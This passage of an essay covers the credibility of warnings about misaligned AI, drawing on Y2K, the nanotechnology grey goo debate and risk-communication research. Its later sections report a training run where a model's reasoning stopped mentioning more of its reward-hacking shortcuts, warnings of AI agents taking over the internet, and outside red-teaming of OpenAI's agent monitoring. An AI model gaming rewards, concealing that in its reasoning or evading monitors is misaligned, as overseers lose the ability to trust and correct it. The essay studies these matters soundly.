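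Quiggin answers that borrowed repairs can't explain much if the danger was in vast numbers of separate devices that somebody had to check one by one. He also asks why, if borrowing did work, Australia didn't do as Italy did and save some of the estimated A$12 billion it spent. One country could have done this, but if every country had waited, there would have been no repairs to borrow.

The warning was weakest on devices with embedded chips. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2–3% of these chips to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, tests pointed to 0.001%. For factories with 10,000 chips each, that lowered the expected number of failures from 200–300 per factory to one for every ten factories. This supports Quiggin, though the lower figure came from testing that the warning had prompted.

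Quiggin also thinks the evidence was decisive by mid-1999. Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system in 1999, so his best estimate for 2000 was zero. That estimate is reasonable, but it could have been wrong. If the expected number of critical failures in 1999 had been three, there would still have been a 5% chance of seeing none, and between five and six would have been expected in 2000. Organizations had also repaired many systems by mid-1999.

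The committee judged that the spending was justified because, in 1998 and early 1999, the risks of inaction looked "too dire to justify a lesser effort." Neither the committee nor Quiggin was neutral, since the committee had spent two years urging people to make that effort and Quiggin had publicly doubted the scare in 1999. They are also partly answering different questions, because a precaution can be sensible even if it turns out not to have been needed.

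Both can also be right about different systems. Repairing a system in advance makes sense if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that it will fail, *L* is the loss if it does, including the late repair, and *C* is the cost of repairing it early. Suppose an early repair costs $100,000 and the chance of failure is 20%. For an office payroll that would lose $200,000, the expected loss is $40,000, so the office should wait. For a bank's payment system that would lose $20 million, it is $4 million, so the bank should repair it. But *L* also depends on what everyone else does. If every office waits, they will all need the same programmers in the first week of January.

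Researchers could narrow the dispute with better evidence. They could compare organizations in the same industry that ran software written in-house, which nobody else's repairs could have fixed. If those that did little had few costly failures, Quiggin would be right about that kind of system. Researchers could also check companies' records from before the repairs to see how often a test with the clock set forward stopped something important, and how long a fix took. Where the old programs survive, they could still run them with the date set to 2000.

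Hardly anyone has studied the Y2K effort. Quiggin notes that Australia's report on its whole program ran to 17 pages and did not analyze costs and benefits. Umpleby had expected academic interest to rise dramatically in January 2000, but press and public interest collapsed instead, and he feared that scholars would never take up the subject. Knights and colleagues call this "Y2K amnesia" and note that companies quickly took down their web pages about the bug.

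### A warning without a date

De Jager compares himself with the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg, but thinks his task was easier. "Mine had a specific date," he told Columbia Engineering. The date set a deadline for the repairs, and once it had passed, nobody could claim for long that the disaster was still to come.

Most warnings about misaligned AI don't have a fixed date, as Y2K did. Suppose developers slow down and spend heavily on alignment, and by 2036 no AI system has escaped human control. Some people will credit the work, some will say there was never any danger, and others will say the danger hasn't arrived yet. Events up to that point may not prove this last group wrong. Coxon did give a date, the end of the decade. If it passes without the harm he warned about, the preparedness paradox will apply to his warning too, and his credibility may suffer as it can after a false alarm.

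AI may also have no comparison case like Italy. A country that ignored Y2K mainly risked its own computers, but an AI system that escaped control in one country could do damage in every country. Even if a careless developer has no accidents, the reason may be that it copied safety methods from careful ones, just as a country that ignored Y2K may have benefited from software repaired elsewhere.

Part of an AI warning can still be checked after people have acted on it. Better defenses might prevent the internet takeover that Amodei warned of in September 2026, but a test on a sealed network would still show whether he was right about what AI agents could do. De Jager tested his computer in a similar way, by moving its clock.

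## Nanotechnology: one vision used as sales pitch and as threat

In *Engines Of Creation* (1986), K. Eric Drexler described "assemblers," machines far smaller than a cell that would build things by putting each molecule exactly where it belonged. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) lists what he expected from them, including pollution-free manufacture of almost anything, something close to immortality, and the colonization of the solar system. In a chapter of the same book called "Engines of Destruction," Drexler warned that self-copying assemblers and "thinking machines pose basic threats to people and to life on Earth." The assemblers did not exist, so nobody could test the warning on them.

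### Why the promise and the threat share a premise

A single assembler would be useless. A gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and Drexler expected molecular machines to work at around a million steps per second. If each step placed one atom, building one gram would take

5 × 10²² / 10⁶ = 5 × 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 1.6 billion years

Drexler's solution was to have assemblers build more assemblers. In the book's example, each one copies itself in 1,000 seconds, so the number doubles about every 17 minutes. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there are 2³⁶, or about 69 billion. Together they could build the gram in eight or nine days, and ten more doublings would cut that to about 12 minutes. Goods would then cost little more than their raw materials.

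The same doubling makes assemblers frightening. Drexler calculated that the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days if they didn't run out of materials first. In the scenario known as "grey goo," replicators escape and turn living things into more replicators. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes his example of artificial bacteria that could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days."

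Grey goo requires more than copying, however. The replicators would also have to find energy and materials in the open, and people would have to fail to stop them. The two forecasts can be written as

P(abundance) = P(assemblers work) × P(people use them well | they work)

P(grey goo) = P(assemblers work) × P(replicators run wild | they work)

Anyone who argues that molecular assemblers can't work is arguing that both the promised benefits and the feared disaster are less likely. Someone who wants to show that only the disaster is less likely has to argue that people could control the assemblers.

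### From funding to fear

The promise attracted scientists and probably money. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering carbon molecules called fullerenes, said that reading Drexler's book in 1991 had led him into nanotechnology. He became a leading advocate of a national research program, which President Clinton proposed in January 2000. Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World* describes governments committing huge research budgets to the field before it had any products to sell. The New Atlantis argued that lawmakers in Washington thought they were investing in Drexler's vision rather than "stain-free nano-pants." That is hard to prove, since faster electronics and better medicines were also reasons to spend the money.

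Drexler also used the danger to argue for research. He wrote that the potential for abuse made it imperative for the United States and its allies to pursue the technology vigorously, and that failing to develop it would amount to "unilateral disarmament." Amodei later made much the same argument about AI.

Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, recalls in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) that he felt good about nanotechnology after first reading Drexler's book. A decade later, after a physicist told him that molecular electronics would soon be practical, he went back to the book and was dismayed at how little he had remembered of its section on dangers. He had become more confident that the technology would work, which made both the promise and the threat more real to him. He wanted researchers to give up the most dangerous lines of work. *The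 Invisible Future*, a reply to his essay, placed him alongside Einstein and Oppenheimer as someone who warned about technology but was clearly no Luddite.

Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* dramatized the fear with a swarm of escaped nanorobots. In January 2003 the ETC Group, a small Canadian organization that had campaigned against GM seeds, published a report on nanotechnology. The report discussed runaway replication, but the group wanted a moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials, which was already under way.

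That spring, British newspapers reported that Prince Charles feared grey goo. Charles wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the expression and did not believe that tiny robots would devour the planet. Three months later, Prost (2004) still told French readers in *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies* that Charles had raised the possibility under the influence of *Prey*. People evidently remembered the frightening version better than the correction, which fits the experiments on retelling.

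### Drexler against Smalley

Smalley thought assemblers were impossible. In a 2001 article, he argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit, because they would be made of atoms themselves, and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler answered in an open letter, which Chemical & Engineering News published in December 2003 with three further letters. He wrote that his assemblers had no such fingers and would position whole reactive molecules, somewhat as enzymes do.

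Smalley replied that known enzymes work only in water and can't make steel or silicon crystals. Drexler then described factories with computers and conveyor belts instead of enzymes. Smalley objected that pushing two molecules together usually produces the wrong reaction, much as pushing a boy and a girl together doesn't make them fall in love.

The exchange did not settle whether assemblers could work. Drexler had calculations but had not built a device, and Smalley's good reasons for doubt did not prove that assemblers were impossible. In 2006, a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how well such systems might eventually perform.

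Both men wanted more nanotechnology research, and each accused the other of endangering it. Smalley feared that talk of disaster would cost the field public support. He had read essays by 30 Houston schoolchildren. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating robots were possible, and most of those were deeply worried. "You and people around you have scared our children," he told Drexler. Drexler thought false reassurance would lead to a "destructive backlash." Kurzweil (2003), in *The Drexler-Smalley debate on molecular assembly*, sided with Drexler and complained that Smalley's position "denies both the promise and the peril." He predicted that molecular assembly would be helping to overcome poverty and disease by the 2020s, but nobody has built an assembler yet.

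Two days after the letters appeared, President George W. Bush signed a law authorizing $3.7 billion for nanotechnology over four years. KurzweilAI's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* (2003) describes a national policy that excluded molecular assembly. Officials had come to define nanotechnology by size, as work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometers (billionths of a meter). That definition covers products such as stain-resistant trousers and does not require assemblers. The official program thus kept the exciting name but left out the technology that was supposed to bring both abundance and catastrophe.

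Drexler chose to separate the promise from the threat. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that large-scale molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-living replicators. A desktop factory could build products, including more factories, but its machinery would be fixed in place and could not feed itself in the wild. According to *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), a press release about the paper, Drexler still held that runaway replicators were physically possible but thought nobody needed to build them.

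In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, he called grey goo an "obsolete distraction" but said that advanced nanotechnology still raised serious concerns. He quoted an Australian newspaper that reported him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, that powerful new weapons were a far more serious danger. He remarked that people had described him as both a proponent and an opponent of nanotechnology, but that this report made him both in one paragraph. The two statements are compatible if the first was about accidents and the second about deliberate use, but the report left out that distinction.

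### A warning that laboratories could test

In 2003 Britain's science minister, Lord Sainsbury, asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to study nanotechnology. Corporate Watch (2004), a group critical of industry, suspected that he wanted eminent scientists to declare the technology safe. A member of the study's working group wrote in Physics World that scare stories and announcements of breakthroughs were appearing almost weekly, which made it hard to separate "hype from hope."

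Their report, published in July 2004, found no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future, and it set grey goo aside. The scientists were more concerned about nanoparticles and nanotubes, which factories were already making. A material that is harmless in lumps may behave differently as a very fine powder, because fine particles have far more surface for their mass and can travel deeper into the lungs. The report recommended that regulators treat such particles as new chemicals, that laboratories handle them as if hazardous, and that companies avoid releasing them into the environment until researchers knew more. Corporate Watch concluded that the scientists had vindicated the campaigners.

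Toxicologists could test this warning by experiment, which wasn't possible for grey goo. In 2008 Craig Poland and colleagues injected carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice. Long, straight nanotubes caused inflammation and scarring like that from asbestos, while short or tangled ones did not. Manufacturers learned which shapes to worry about, though the experiment didn't show that workers would inhale enough to fall ill.

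The warning about nanoparticles replaced the one about runaway assemblers but did not refute it. Nanoparticle tests cannot show whether assemblers could run wild, so the report needed a separate judgment that nobody was close to building them. Testing also costs money, and in 2007 the Council for Science and Technology, which advises the British government, criticized slow progress on the safety research. *A beacon or just a landmark?* (Responsible Nano Forum, 2009) collected experts' reflections on how much the report had achieved.

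### What the public made of it

Many people had no view of nanotechnology. In a 2009 meta-analysis of 22 surveys from North America, Europe and Japan, Terre Satterfield and colleagues found that about half of respondents knew nothing about it. People who expected more benefit than risk outnumbered those who expected the reverse by three to one, but 44% were unsure. Besley (2010), in *Current research on public perceptions of nanotechnology*, adds that people more familiar with nanotechnology viewed it only slightly more favorably, and that press coverage was rare and mostly about progress.

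Nanotechnology scientists were more optimistic than the public overall but more worried about some risks. Dietram Scheufele and colleagues (2007) surveyed 363 of them and 1,015 other American adults. About 30% of the scientists were concerned about new health problems, compared with 20% of the public, and 20% about new pollution, compared with 15%. The public worried more about privacy and jobs. *Risk Perceptions Starting to Shift?*, which questioned the same Americans more than once, likewise found that their views increasingly differed from the experts' mainly on risks to society. The experts' concern about health is hard to dismiss as promotion, because warning about toxic particles doesn't make a product sound powerful.

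Many researchers expected people to like nanotechnology more as they learned about it. Kahan, Braman and colleagues tested this on 1,862 Americans in December 2006 and reported the results in *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions* (2008). About 1,500 participants read only a short definition, and about 350 also read a paragraph each on possible benefits and possible risks. Both groups then rated the balance from 1 (risks greatly outweigh benefits) to 4 (benefits greatly outweigh risks). A questionnaire had sorted participants by worldview. Individualists dislike interference with markets, communitarians put the group first, hierarchs respect established authority, and egalitarians want a more equal society.

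| Group | Average with definition only | Average with balanced information |
|---|---|---|
| Individualists | 2.62 | 2.73 |
| Communitarians | 2.70 | 2.54 |
| Hierarchs | 2.64 | 2.72 |
| Egalitarians | 2.67 | 2.58 |
| Everyone | 2.66 | 2.65 |

The information barely changed the overall average, but it moved the groups apart. Communitarians were slightly more favorable than individualists (by 0.08 points) when given only the definition, but individualists were more favorable by 0.19 points when both groups were given balanced information. A reader's values may therefore act as distrust does in Bayesian models of polarization.

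The published version, *Cultural cognition of the risks and benefits of nanotechnology* (2009), calls this strong evidence. That overstates the result, because the shifts were small and came from comparing separate groups. The split between individualists and communitarians passed the usual 5% threshold only on a one-sided test, which is easier to pass, and the split between hierarchs and egalitarians missed the threshold even on that test. The text about risks mentioned inhaled particles and spying devices, not grey goo, so the experiment can't show how people would have reacted to a warning of extinction.

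The same research program also varied the speaker. Kahan and Rejeski (2009), in *Toward a Comprehensive Strategy for Nanotechnology Risk Communication*, report that when fictional experts made the arguments, people tended to side with the expert whose values seemed closest to their own, whichever position that expert took. When people saw experts with values like theirs on both sides, their views tended to converge. None of these experts stood to profit, but the result suggests that listeners may consider whether a speaker shares their values before they consider what the speaker stands to gain.

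In another of their experiments, emphasizing that nanotechnology could protect people from arsenic in water or from biological weapons unexpectedly made nanotechnology seem riskier. Kahan and Rejeski think people's anxiety about those dangers spread to nanotechnology. A company that presents its AI as a defense against other people's dangerous AI might have the same problem, though nobody seems to have tested this.

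A 2007 poll was less reassuring about the effect of information. *Public Involvement Network News*, a US Environmental Protection Agency newsletter, reports that 51% of Americans would not judge the balance of risks and benefits. Among people who had heard nothing about nanotechnology, the share who thought the risks would outweigh the benefits rose from 4% to 31% after they heard a short description of both. Many were probably forming their first opinion, and the poll had no comparison group. But the rise shows how quickly a calm public might have become worried if it had started paying attention.

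### Magic Nano

In late March 2006, German discount shops began selling Magic Nano, a spray for sealing glass and bathroom tiles. Within days, around 100 people reported coughing or trouble breathing, and six went to hospital with fluid in their lungs. The manufacturer recalled the spray. Newspapers abroad reported what looked like the first health scare caused by nanotechnology, and the ETC Group renewed its call for a moratorium.

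Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment announced in May that the spray contained no nanoparticles. The name apparently referred to the very thin film it left on the tiles. A pump version had caused no similar injuries, so suspicion fell on the fine droplets from the aerosol can.

The manufacturer had put "nano" on the can because the word suggested advanced technology. Because of that word, people then took an accident with an aerosol as a warning about the whole field. Chemists could correct the mistake within two months because they had a can to analyze.

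### Why no backlash followed

Kahan and Rejeski feared in 2009 that nanotechnology would meet the same public opposition as GM food. That year, Pacific Standard's *The Public Will Walk With Nanotech — For Now* reported no sustained popular outcry so far, and none on the scale of the GM dispute has followed.

Low public attention is the best-supported explanation, since people rarely boycott what they haven't heard of. IEEE Spectrum cites American polls in which the share who had "heard a lot" about nanotechnology fell from 10% in 2006 to 6% a year later and eventually to 5%. But Europeans also knew little about GM food until BSE and unlabeled soya got their attention, so this explanation mostly raises the question of why attention to nanotechnology stayed low.

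Shoppers could also see some benefit in nanotechnology, whereas the first GM crops mainly helped farmers. By mid-2010 manufacturers were advertising more than 1,000 products, including cosmetics, as using nanotechnology. But benefits may not be enough when people have to eat the product. Besley describes a survey by Michael Siegrist in which people found food made healthier with nanotechnology less attractive than the unmodified food. Nanotechnology may have avoided a backlash partly because so little of it was visibly in food.

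Governments and foundations also paid early on for public discussions and research on attitudes, hoping to avoid the mistakes of the GM dispute. These efforts can't have calmed the public directly if only one person in 20 had heard much about nanotechnology. They may have helped indirectly, by making companies and regulators more careful and giving critics an official hearing, but there is no comparable country that skipped them against which to test this.

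Finally, investigators never traced a serious accident to nanoparticles in a consumer product. But GM food had no proven casualties either, and Pusztai's disputed research on GM potatoes was enough to set off a public controversy in 1999. An accident might have caused a backlash against nanotechnology, but a backlash could also have happened without one. The most plausible explanation is that few people were paying attention and there was no familiar food they could refuse to buy, though a single case can't show how much each factor mattered.

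### How far AI is comparable

AI has little of this protection. The public already worries about it, and incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face have occurred. Of the explanations, visible benefit to users most clearly applies to AI, at least for chatbots.

Officials could also drop assemblers from nanotechnology because nobody had built one and the research on materials didn't need them. AI companies can't drop powerful AI from their plans, because it is what they are trying to build and sell. The failure of assemblers to appear doesn't suggest that warnings about AI will prove unfounded, since AI systems exist and are improving quickly.

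The promise and danger of AI, like those of nanotechnology, both depend on the technology becoming very capable. A critic who dismisses AI catastrophe because AI will never be very capable must also dismiss most of what investors hope for. A company that promotes the benefits and plays down the danger needs a separate reason to think that people will stay in control. Drexler and Phoenix could at least point to a design in which the machines lacked the parts needed to survive on their own. By Hubinger's account, Anthropic doesn't yet have even a plan for superintelligence.

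## How to make warnings about misaligned AI credible

People who warn about misaligned AI usually can't test the danger in a laboratory, as toxicologists did with nanoparticles, so they have to give listeners other reasons to believe them. Several practices seem to help, though most of the evidence comes from weather forecasting, mock trials and medicine.

### Admitting a stake and paying a cost

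A speaker who says what she stands to gain gives listeners a fact they need to judge her warning and keeps critics from exposing it later. Trial lawyers call this tactic "stealing thunder." In mock trials that Kipling Williams and colleagues ran in 1993, damaging information hurt a side less when that side revealed it first.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore (2005) had people guess the value of coins in a jar, helped by advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was high. These advisers suggested about $20 on average if the guessers didn't know about the incentive, and about $24 if they did. Perhaps they felt free to exaggerate once the guessers knew, or wanted to make up for the discount they expected. The guessers did discount the advice, but not by enough, and their guesses became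 less accurate.

AI companies gain little by keeping quiet about their financial interest, because everybody knows what they sell. But an executive who admits to owning shares can't rely on listeners to adjust for that interest accurately, so the warning still needs other support.

Speakers can support a warning by making a personal sacrifice. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied volunteers who promoted solar panels in 58 Connecticut towns. Volunteers who had bought panels through the program themselves recruited about 63% more residents than those who hadn't. The buyers may have been more enthusiastic, but in follow-up experiments, people were also more persuaded by an organizer who had bought the panels. As in the costly-signal calculation, a sacrifice is informative only if an insincere speaker would be less willing to make it.

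A developer that stops work alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, which is the usual objection to asking developers to back their warnings with a sacrifice. It could make a smaller sacrifice instead, such as delaying a product until outsiders have tested it, publishing a result that embarrasses it, or promising to pause if named competitors do the same. The promise would require little of the developer until those competitors accepted, but everyone would then see whether it kept its word.

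### Giving probabilities and their basis

Coxon's "could" covers anything from one in a million to near certainty. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "unlikely" means one below 33%.

Readers don't interpret the IPCC's probability terms as the panel defines them. David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por (2009) gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. Most answers were closer to 50% than the panel intended, and giving readers the table of definitions helped little. Interpretations also varied with readers' views on climate change. Putting the numbers into the sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)," brought readers closer to the intended meaning. Budescu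 and colleagues found the same pattern in a 2014 study of 24 countries.

Adam Harris and Adam Corner (2011) found that people read the same phrase, such as "unlikely", as a higher probability when it described a worse outcome. A researcher who calls extinction "unlikely" may therefore alarm people more than she intends, while one who calls it "very likely" may alarm them less than she intends.

Some scientists worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in experiments with 5,780 people and found that a numerical range lowered trust only slightly, while a vague statement that the figure was uncertain lowered it more. The experiments used figures that statisticians can measure, such as unemployment. A range for the probability of extinction would also need a plain statement of where it came from, such as "this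 is my own judgment, and no calculation supports it." Without that, readers may take Hubinger's 10% for the same sort of number as a 10% chance of rain.

### What astronomers can calculate

In December 2024 a telescope in Chile detected 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters across that seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth on December 22, 2032. An asteroid that size could devastate a city. Astronomers rate such dangers on the Torino scale, which Richard Binzel of MIT devised in the 1990s. It combines the probability and energy of an impact into a single number from 0, for no real hazard, to 10, for a certain collision that threatens civilization.

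NASA's estimate passed 1% in late January 2025, which put the asteroid at level 3. The estimate peaked at 3.1% on February 18 and fell below 0.01% within a week, so the rating went back to 0.

This pattern is normal for an asteroid that is going to miss. Astronomers start with a long stretch of space through which the asteroid might pass, and new observations shorten it. If every point on the stretch is equally likely, then

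P(impact) ≈ diameter of Earth / length of the stretch

Earth is about 12,700 kilometers wide, so if an asteroid could cross Earth's path anywhere along a 1.27-million-kilometer stretch that includes Earth, the chance of impact is about 1%. If new observations narrow the stretch to 420,000 kilometers and Earth is still inside it, the chance rises to 3%. It falls to near zero once an observation puts Earth outside the stretch. The official description of level 3 on the Torino asteroid hazard scale prepares readers for this drop by stating that new observations will most likely lower the rating to 0.

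Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact because they know the laws of motion, can measure the same object again and know how large their errors usually are. Separate teams at NASA and the European Space Agency can compare results. AI researchers have no accepted theory that connects the features of an AI model to the chance of losing control of it, and there are no past superintelligent systems to count. Averaging the opinions of a thousand researchers doesn't supply the missing theory. Developers also keep changing the models, partly in response to warnings, whereas an asteroid's path doesn't depend on what anyone says about it.

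A graded warning scale can lose its meaning if no calculation determines the level. In 2002 the United States introduced a five-level, color-coded terrorism alert. The national level never dropped below the middle one, and citizens could not tell what evidence would have lowered it. The government abandoned the system in 2011.

AI companies do grade something narrower, which is a model's dangerous capabilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, assesses it against "critical capability levels," thresholds at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Like hurricane categories, which rate a storm's wind, these levels describe how dangerous a model could be rather than how likely it is to cause harm. They can still be useful if a company publishes in advance which test results would move a model up or down, and if someone outside the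 company does the grading.

### Saying what would prove the warning wrong

A speaker who says what result would count against her takes a risk that a promoter would rather avoid. She can also keep more of her credibility after a mistake if she was open about her doubts. Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues (2007) had mock jurors read testimony from two witnesses, one certain of everything and the other unsure about a minor detail. At first the certain witness seemed more credible. When jurors learned that both had been wrong about the detail, they found the unsure witness more credible.

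People can't usefully test a forecast of extinction before its date, but they can test forecasts of some of the steps toward it, such as Amodei's forecast about AI agents taking over the internet. If such a forecast fails, though, people may see it as a false alarm and ignore the next one.

Meteorologists have studied that risk for years because about three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in areas with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). After they adjusted for other differences, a one-standard-deviation increase in the ratio was associated with 12–29% more deaths and 14–32% more injuries. They also found that earlier warnings saved lives to about the same extent, so forecasters couldn't reduce casualties just by warning more or less readily.

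Other researchers have found little sign of the effect. JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto (2019) surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. The false-alarm ratio in a person's county didn't predict whether they would take shelter, and people didn't know the ratio accurately. Those who thought false alarms were more common were somewhat more likely to act. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people on the South Carolina coast evacuated before hurricanes.

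Simmons and Sutter counted real casualties, which is an advantage over asking people what they do, but they couldn't observe why people died. Areas with many false alarms may differ from others in unmeasured ways.

In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and advice that was sometimes a false alarm. They made worse decisions both when false alarms were very common and when they were very rare. Lowering the false alarm rate slightly made no significant difference. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions.

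People who warn about misaligned AI should probably worry less about avoiding every false alarm and more about attaching a probability to each warning. If someone warns of five independent events that each have a 10% chance of happening, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of them will happen. If she told listeners only that each event "could" happen, they will then think she is a crank.

People may tire of repeated AI warnings faster than they tire of tornado warnings. Sheltering in a basement takes half an hour, while slowing AI takes years and a lot of money, so people have more reason to resent a false alarm about AI. AI warnings also come from executives, former employees and professors rather than from one agency whose record anyone can look up, and a listener may blame all of them for one person's wrong prediction.

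### Asking for something specific and recording what was done

A 1965 experiment supports Forlini's complaint that Coxon's remedy was too vague. Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The more frightening booklets changed attitudes but didn't lead to more vaccinations. About 3% of students who read only a booklet got vaccinated, compared with about 28% of those who also received a campus map with the health center marked and a request to plan a time to go. These percentages represent only a handful of students, but a 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, covering more than 27,000 people, also found that frightening messages worked better when they told people they could do something effective.

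Readers of an AI warning can't protect themselves by visiting a health center, and the tests of messages about jobs and children measured only what people said would influence them. A warning can at least ask for action from someone able to take it, such as a legislator who could require reports of AI break-outs.

Naming a remedy can make people doubt the problem. Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay (2014) told participants about a forecast of rising temperatures. Among Republicans, 55% accepted the forecast when the proposed remedy relied on the free market, but only 22% did when it relied on regulation. The samples were small, but the result fits the reaction of critics such as Sacks, who treated Amodei's proposals as an attempt at regulatory capture. A company could publish its evidence separately from its proposals, so that people who dislike the proposals can still use the evidence. It could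 also ask for a rule that would cost it more than it would cost its competitors.

If a warning leads to a remedy that works, the harm doesn't happen and the warning looks false. This is called the preparedness paradox. Voters also rarely reward prevention. Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra (2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though, by the researchers' estimate, each dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

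Developers can make their warnings more credible by recording, before they repair a fault, how often it occurs and what they expect to happen without the repair. Afterwards, they can keep the old version of the model in a sealed environment and run the same test on both versions. Outsiders would need to be able to repeat the test, because developers could choose to record only their successes.

### One finding written in three ways

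Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon describes a mistake in an earlier training run. Developers often lower a model's score for reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good grade without properly doing the task. In this run, the penalty accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end. Words associated with hacking became 61% rarer, while features of the answers that suggest hacking became 26% more common.

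A newspaper could report this as doom:

> Google's AI has learned to hide its cheating, and humans are losing control.

A marketing department could turn it into a boast:

> Our models now find ingenious solutions without having to spell out their reasoning, and our world-class safety team was the first to measure this ability.

A bounded warning takes longer:

In one small training run, which was not part of any production model, we accidentally penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this penalty, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. We don't know how large the effect would be in other models. Developers should avoid penalizing models for what they write in their reasoning. We would doubt our conclusion if others repeated both runs and found no difference.

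| Fact | Doom | Boast | Bounded warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reasoning left out more of the shortcuts | Yes | Only as a skill | Yes |
| The shortcuts were a way of cheating on the task | Yes | No | Yes |
| The size of the change | No | No | Yes |
| The developers made a mistake | No | No | Yes |
| It was a small run outside any production model | No | No | Yes |
| A comparable run did not show the same fall in mentions | No | No | Yes |

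The doom headline and the boast both leave out the developers' mistake and make the model seem cleverer than the evidence shows. The headline also adds an intention to hide, which the figures can't establish. A reader who sees only "36.4%" might think the model cheated on a third of its tasks, but the figure is a share of the shortcuts.

The bounded version isn't as reassuring as it could be. If shortcuts grew by 26%, as the features associated with them did, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number left unmentioned would have risen roughly fourfold, from about 11 to about 46, although their share only tripled. This estimate is rough because the features are an indirect sign of hacking.

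Hardly anyone will repeat a warning that long, and the retelling experiments suggest that its caveats would be among the first details lost. Writers can make this less likely by putting the main caveat in the same sentence as the frightening number.

Such mistakes also don't necessarily all have the same effect. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines a similar error at OpenAI, where programs that graded some models could see the models' reasoning. OpenAI presented evidence that the error had not made the models harder to monitor, and the reviewer, who works for a separate nonprofit, mostly agreed. The review also says Anthropic had made the same kind of error.

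### Outside checks and who permits them

An outsider who confirms a company's finding removes the suspicion that the company invented it. The best evidence on how to organize this comes from a study of pollution audits in Gujarat, India (Duflo et al., 2013). Each factory there normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, a central fund paid them, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited cut emissions.

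AI evaluation looks more like the old system in that companies choose whom to let in. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a review that the nonprofit METR published on October 22. One employee of METR and one of Redwood Research spent three weeks at OpenAI examining how it monitors its own AI agents for misbehavior. They could read the company's code and internal documents, and they interviewed about a dozen of its staff. They found weaknesses and gave OpenAI a 61-page report.

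The public got a much shorter account. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI could remove anything it considered confidential or sensitive "in its sole discretion." OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

A power to remove findings weakens good news more than bad news. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's safeguards have a serious fault. An evaluator would find such a fault 80% of the time and would never report one that isn't there. If the evaluator can publish everything, a clean report should lower the listener's estimate to

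0.3 × 0.2 / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7) = 8%

If the company would remove half of all serious findings, a faulty company gets a clean report 60% of the time, and the same calculation gives 20%. A published fault is equally convincing whether or not the company would remove findings. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that the METR review is better evidence of weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring than a favorable review on the same terms would have been of their absence.

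Evaluators can limit the loss of credibility by saying whether the missing material affects their conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

Outside evaluators' access has grown since then. In October Anthropic began giving a METR team access like that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish its results and that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can require METR to remove some sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,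 welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's pledge to match Anthropic's offer.

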